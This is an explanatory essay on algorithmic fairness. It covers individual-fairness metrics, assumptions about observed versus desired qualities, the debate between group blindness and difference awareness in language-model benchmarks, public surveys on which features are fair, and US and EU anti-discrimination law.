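The pipeline finds features that influence a model without being mentioned, whereas a missing feature should influence the decision but doesn't. If a score uses the test result and gender but not public service, the pipeline could detect the effect of gender. But adding public service to an application would not change the score, so the pipeline would drop public service even though its absence from the score caused the problem. If the score used only the test result, gender would have no effect either, and the pipeline would flag neither attribute.

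An auditor could adapt the method by keeping the attributes that have no effect and asking experts which should have one. This would require more testing, because the pipeline stops early when an attribute seems unlikely to reach statistical significance, and a small effect can look like no effect.

The influences that the pipeline finds may also be clues to a missing feature. A preference for formal writing could be a prejudice, or formality could be a proxy for something the application doesn't state, such as how reliably the applicant has paid earlier bills. An auditor could test this by adding the same payment history to both versions of each application. If formality had been a proxy for payment history, the preference should shrink.

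## Whether group membership is ever a relevant feature, and who decides

An experiment can show that a loan model favours formal writing because formality is a proxy for payment history, but not whether payment history should affect the loan, or whether an applicant's gender or race ever should. Someone has to decide that before anyone can call a feature missing or an association unwanted.

### Treating similar people similarly

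Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that people who are similar for the purposes of a decision should be treated similarly. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) relates this to Aristotle's idea of "justice as consistency". To make the rule exact, let d(x, y) be a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much two people differ in ways that matter for the task. Let M(x) be the probabilities that a system gives to each outcome for person x. The rule is

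D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures the distance between two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, D is the difference in the chance of a yes. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of an interview, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

The rule uses probabilities because any firm cut-off puts some nearly identical people on opposite sides. An organisation can satisfy the rule with many different systems, including one that gives everyone the same chance. The rule also places few limits on how the organisation treats people who are very different from each other.

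Whoever defines d therefore decides which features are relevant. Two candidates in the opening example have the same test result, but only one has done public service. An employer may give them different chances only if d counts public service, and the same applies to gender.

Dwork and colleagues consider the need for such a measure one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. Ideally it would reflect the truth about the task, but in practice it would probably be society's best approximation. They suggest that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision.

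Even simple comparisons between people are hard to put into numbers. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) points out that a company may never have decided how much an applicant with a master's degree differs from one with a bachelor's degree and the same experience. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that for a large population, even writing down a suitable measure of such differences may be infeasible.

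The "awareness" in Dwork and colleagues' "Fairness Through Awareness" refers to knowing who is similar, which can require knowing people's groups. In one of their examples, the most talented students in a minority go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance, while the majority does the reverse. An employer that looks for talent among economics graduates will choose the wrong members of the minority, even if it hires the same share of each group. Group membership is relevant here because the same degree indicates different levels of talent in the two groups. An employer that could measure talent directly would not need to know group membership.

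### Desired qualities and observed ones

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) explains why people who accept the similarity rule can still disagree about remedies. It distinguishes the qualities an organisation would like to base a decision on from those it can observe. For example, a college may want students with grit, but it can observe only their answers to a questionnaire about grit.

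Nobody can compare the two sets of qualities directly, so a designer has to assume something about how they are related. Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions:

- **"What you see is what you get".** The observed differences between people are close to the real ones. If d is the real difference between two people and d′ is the observed one, then |d − d′| is never larger than some small number ε.
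- **"We're all equal".** The groups have nearly the same distribution of the desired qualities, so a large observed gap between them comes from the way they were measured.

Suppose that one group averages 60 points on an admissions test and another averages 70. Under the first assumption, the college should use the scores as they are. Under the second, it should correct for the gap, for example by adding 10 points to the first group's scores. The table shows what happens if the real gap is 10 points, zero or something in between:

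| Real gap | If the college uses the scores as they are | If it adds 10 points to the first group's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | No error | Second group 10 points too low |
| 0 points | First group 10 points too low | No error |
| 4 points | First group 6 points too low | Second group 4 points too low |

The test scores are the same in all three rows, so we can't tell from them which row is true. Friedler and colleagues conclude that a remedy that is fair under one assumption is unfair or discriminatory under the other. LEACE and other methods that equalize group averages fit the second assumption. A rubric fits the first, because it relies on the recorded qualifications being accurate.

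Better measurement sometimes helps, as records of illness did in the health-cost study. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, work differently for African American students.

But some people who want to treat groups as equal accept that the measured gap is real. They think it comes from circumstances that applicants could not control, such as the quality of the local school, and should not count against them, so a more accurate test would not change their minds. Friedler and colleagues, drawing on the economist John Roemer, describe this as a disagreement about when in a person's life to level the playing field. A college that wants students who are well prepared now will judge applicants differently from one that wants to make up for unequal schooling.

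### The case for blindness

Supporters of blindness think a system should ignore group membership when it judges people. One reason is that people usually can't choose their race or sex, so it seems unfair to hold these against them.

Another reason is that a generalisation can be true of a group and false of the person being judged. The US Supreme Court relied on this argument in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department had required women to pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Court accepted the statistic but ruled against the department, since many women do not live longer than the average man.

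The opening example has the same problem. A system that records gender but not public service underrates a man with public service by 6 points and a woman with public service by 4, because it rates both by what others of their gender have done.

Equal treatment is also easier to check, for example with a correspondence experiment. A rule that allows some differences in treatment requires someone to decide which ones, and that person may be prejudiced or mistaken. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) argues for awareness of group differences, but warns that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is unfair discrimination and can make those differences seem fixed and legitimate.

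The main objection to blindness is that errors remain when a relevant feature is missing. Supporters of blindness can reply that the developer should record that feature. Isley and colleagues tried to do this with rubric embeddings, which leave out group membership by design.

### The case for awareness

Supporters of awareness answer that ignoring groups can mean ignoring facts, laws or past injustice. Wang and colleagues cite the US military draft, which applies to men but not women. They use the term "difference awareness" for a model's ability to recognise such distinctions.

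Researchers reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by treating all groups alike. They therefore built eight new sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. Four sets concern facts, including which religious groups faced persecution in a given country and when US law allows different treatment. The other four depend on values, such as which of two stereotyped assumptions is more harmful.

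A clothing shop that bans headwear may refuse to let an applicant wear a baseball cap, but it may have to accommodate a hijab, because US law requires employers to make reasonable allowances for religious practice.

The researchers calculated two scores:

difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

A is the number of questions on which the model correctly distinguishes between the groups, B the number on which it picks the wrong group, and C the number on which it wrongly treats the groups the same. W is the number on which it distinguishes between groups it should treat alike. If a model gets 600 of the 1,000 questions about real differences right and wrongly distinguishes between groups on 200 of the other questions, it scores 0.6 for difference awareness and 0.75 for contextual awareness. Guessing gives one third on both.

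Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Google's Gemma-2 9B and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness tests, but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. Some models correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then changed their answer when told to be fair. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to distinguish between groups they should have treated alike.

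The sets about facts provide the stronger evidence, since a wrong answer about the law is wrong whatever one thinks of blindness. The sets about values assume part of what is in dispute. In one, the answer scored as correct is to make a special effort to recruit Black Americans into occupations where they are underrepresented. Someone who opposes such efforts on principle would score low without having overlooked any difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people may hold other values, and advise users to choose the sets that suit their purpose.

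Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested newer models on the four sets about values. They suspected that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler, so they had each model decide whether group membership mattered before answering the question. This method gave the highest difference awareness of the five prompting methods in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

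On the recruitment questions, the two-step prompt raised the difference awareness of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna from 76.8% to 89.7%, but the model's accuracy on questions that called for equal treatment fell from 44% to 14%. In the first step, the model classified group membership as relevant to 96.7% of the questions, although it was relevant to only half, so the prompt had mostly replaced one default with another. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and they might do better in ordinary use.

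As described earlier, adding race to a risk score moved more Black participants into the high-risk half, because their family histories were less complete. In cancer screening, such a change can give more people access to tests, according to *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025).

Including race had the opposite effect in a formula that doctors used to estimate kidney function. The 2009 version multiplied Black patients' results by 1.159, which made their kidneys appear healthier. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant when their result falls to 20. A Black patient whose result would otherwise have been 18 got 20.9 and could not start yet. In 2022, the US transplant network stopped hospitals from using race-based formulas for this purpose, and from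 2023 it required them to credit Black patients with the waiting time they had lost. Since including race helped in one case and did harm in the other, neither always including it nor always leaving it out is a safe rule for all medical scores.

### Which features people consider fair

Surveys can show what the public thinks of particular features. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked 576 people in the United States about COMPAS, a tool that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Participants rated whether it was fair to use each of ten kinds of information in bail decisions. These are some of the results from the 196 participants recruited on Amazon's crowdworking site:

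| Information about the defendant | Share who considered it fair to use |
|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% |
| Own criminal history | 94% |
| Substance abuse | 68% |
| Personality | 46% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% |

Most participants considered five of the ten features unfair, although none of the ten was race or gender. In a pilot survey, participants most often explained their judgements by a feature's relevance, mentioning it in 74% of responses. Many also considered whether the feature was reliable and whether it could cause the outcome.

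Participants in the main survey also rated each feature on eight properties, including privacy and whether a person could choose to change it. A single simple model, given only these ratings, predicted with 88% accuracy whether someone would call a feature fair. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people reason about fairness in similar ways but disagree about the facts, especially what causes what. If so, better evidence could settle some disputes. But some participants may have decided first whether a feature was fair and then rated its properties to match.

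*Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues, 2020), a later survey of 329 people, did include race, gender and age. It found that people across the political spectrum ranked features in a similar order, but left-leaning participants generally considered it less fair to use an algorithm for bail decisions, whatever features it used.

In two experiments with 1,193 people, Lima and colleagues described algorithms that helped to choose whom to interview for a job or release on bail. Some participants read about an algorithm that treated all groups equally. Others read about one that favoured either historically marginalised or historically privileged groups when candidates or defendants were otherwise similar.

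People of all political views liked equal treatment and disliked favouring the privileged, but they disagreed about favouring the marginalised. In hiring, liberals rated favouring the marginalised as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives considered it as unfair as favouring the privileged. In bail decisions, racial minorities approved of it and the racial majority did not.

Lima and colleagues traced part of this disagreement to different beliefs about which groups, if any, are marginalised. Telling participants that hiring or bail decisions were systematically unjust did not change their opinions of the algorithms. A survey can therefore help a developer choose among ordinary features, but it is unlikely to produce agreement on whether group membership is relevant.

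Surveys also ask the public about hypothetical defendants, so the people affected by a decision have no say. Elstner and Potthast's self-descriptions would let those people name the features they think matter.

### What the law permits

Legislators and courts have settled parts of the question for some decisions. In US employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits deliberately treating someone differently because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (disparate treatment). It also prohibits practices that look neutral but disadvantage a group defined by one of these characteristics (disparate impact), unless the employer shows that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, the employer can lose if it refuses a less discriminatory alternative.

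An employer who keeps gender in a scoring formula to make up for a missing feature risks a claim of disparate treatment, even if the formula becomes more accurate. Since 1991, the law has also forbidden employers to adjust test scores or set different pass marks by race or sex. Deleting gender avoids the disparate treatment problem but may leave a disparate impact. Under a rule of thumb from the 1970s, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 28% of men and 20% of women, the ratio is 0.71, and the employer may have to show that the features it uses are relevant to the job.

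The law sometimes lets employers consider group membership. One of Wang and colleagues' legal questions involves a synagogue, which may limit its search for an executive director to Jewish candidates. Employers can sometimes also consider sex or national origin when a job genuinely requires it, but Title VII has no such exception for race.

Recent US policy has moved towards blindness to group membership. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions, but still allowed universities to consider an applicant's account of how race had affected their life if the applicant linked it to a quality such as courage or determination. A system that evaluates essays could therefore give an applicant credit for showing courage, but not for their race. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority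 to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order did not repeal Title VII, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims. Wang and colleagues say this trend does not necessarily make every difference-aware algorithm illegal.

European Union law distinguishes using sensitive data to make a decision from using it to check a system. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as race, religion or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many tools for hiring, university admission and credit scoring. Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other organisations and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

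This exception helps auditors who lack the group labels to measure a racial gap. Gender is not in the EU's special categories of sensitive data, so auditors do not need the exception to test for gender bias, though ordinary data protection law still applies. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an amendment that would extend the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

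### Whose interests count

All these rules assume that the groups consist of people. Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues argued in *Speciesist Bias in AI* (2022) that fairness research should also cover animals, and reported bias against them in image recognition, word embeddings and language models. Farmed animals are the clearest case. An embedding that places "pig" near "pork" accurately reflects how people write about pigs, just as one that places "nurse" near "she" reflects who works as a nurse. People who accept these measurements may still disagree about the first association. Those who think pigs' interests matter may call it a prejudice that helps people overlook suffering, while those who think they don't may see only a fact about food.
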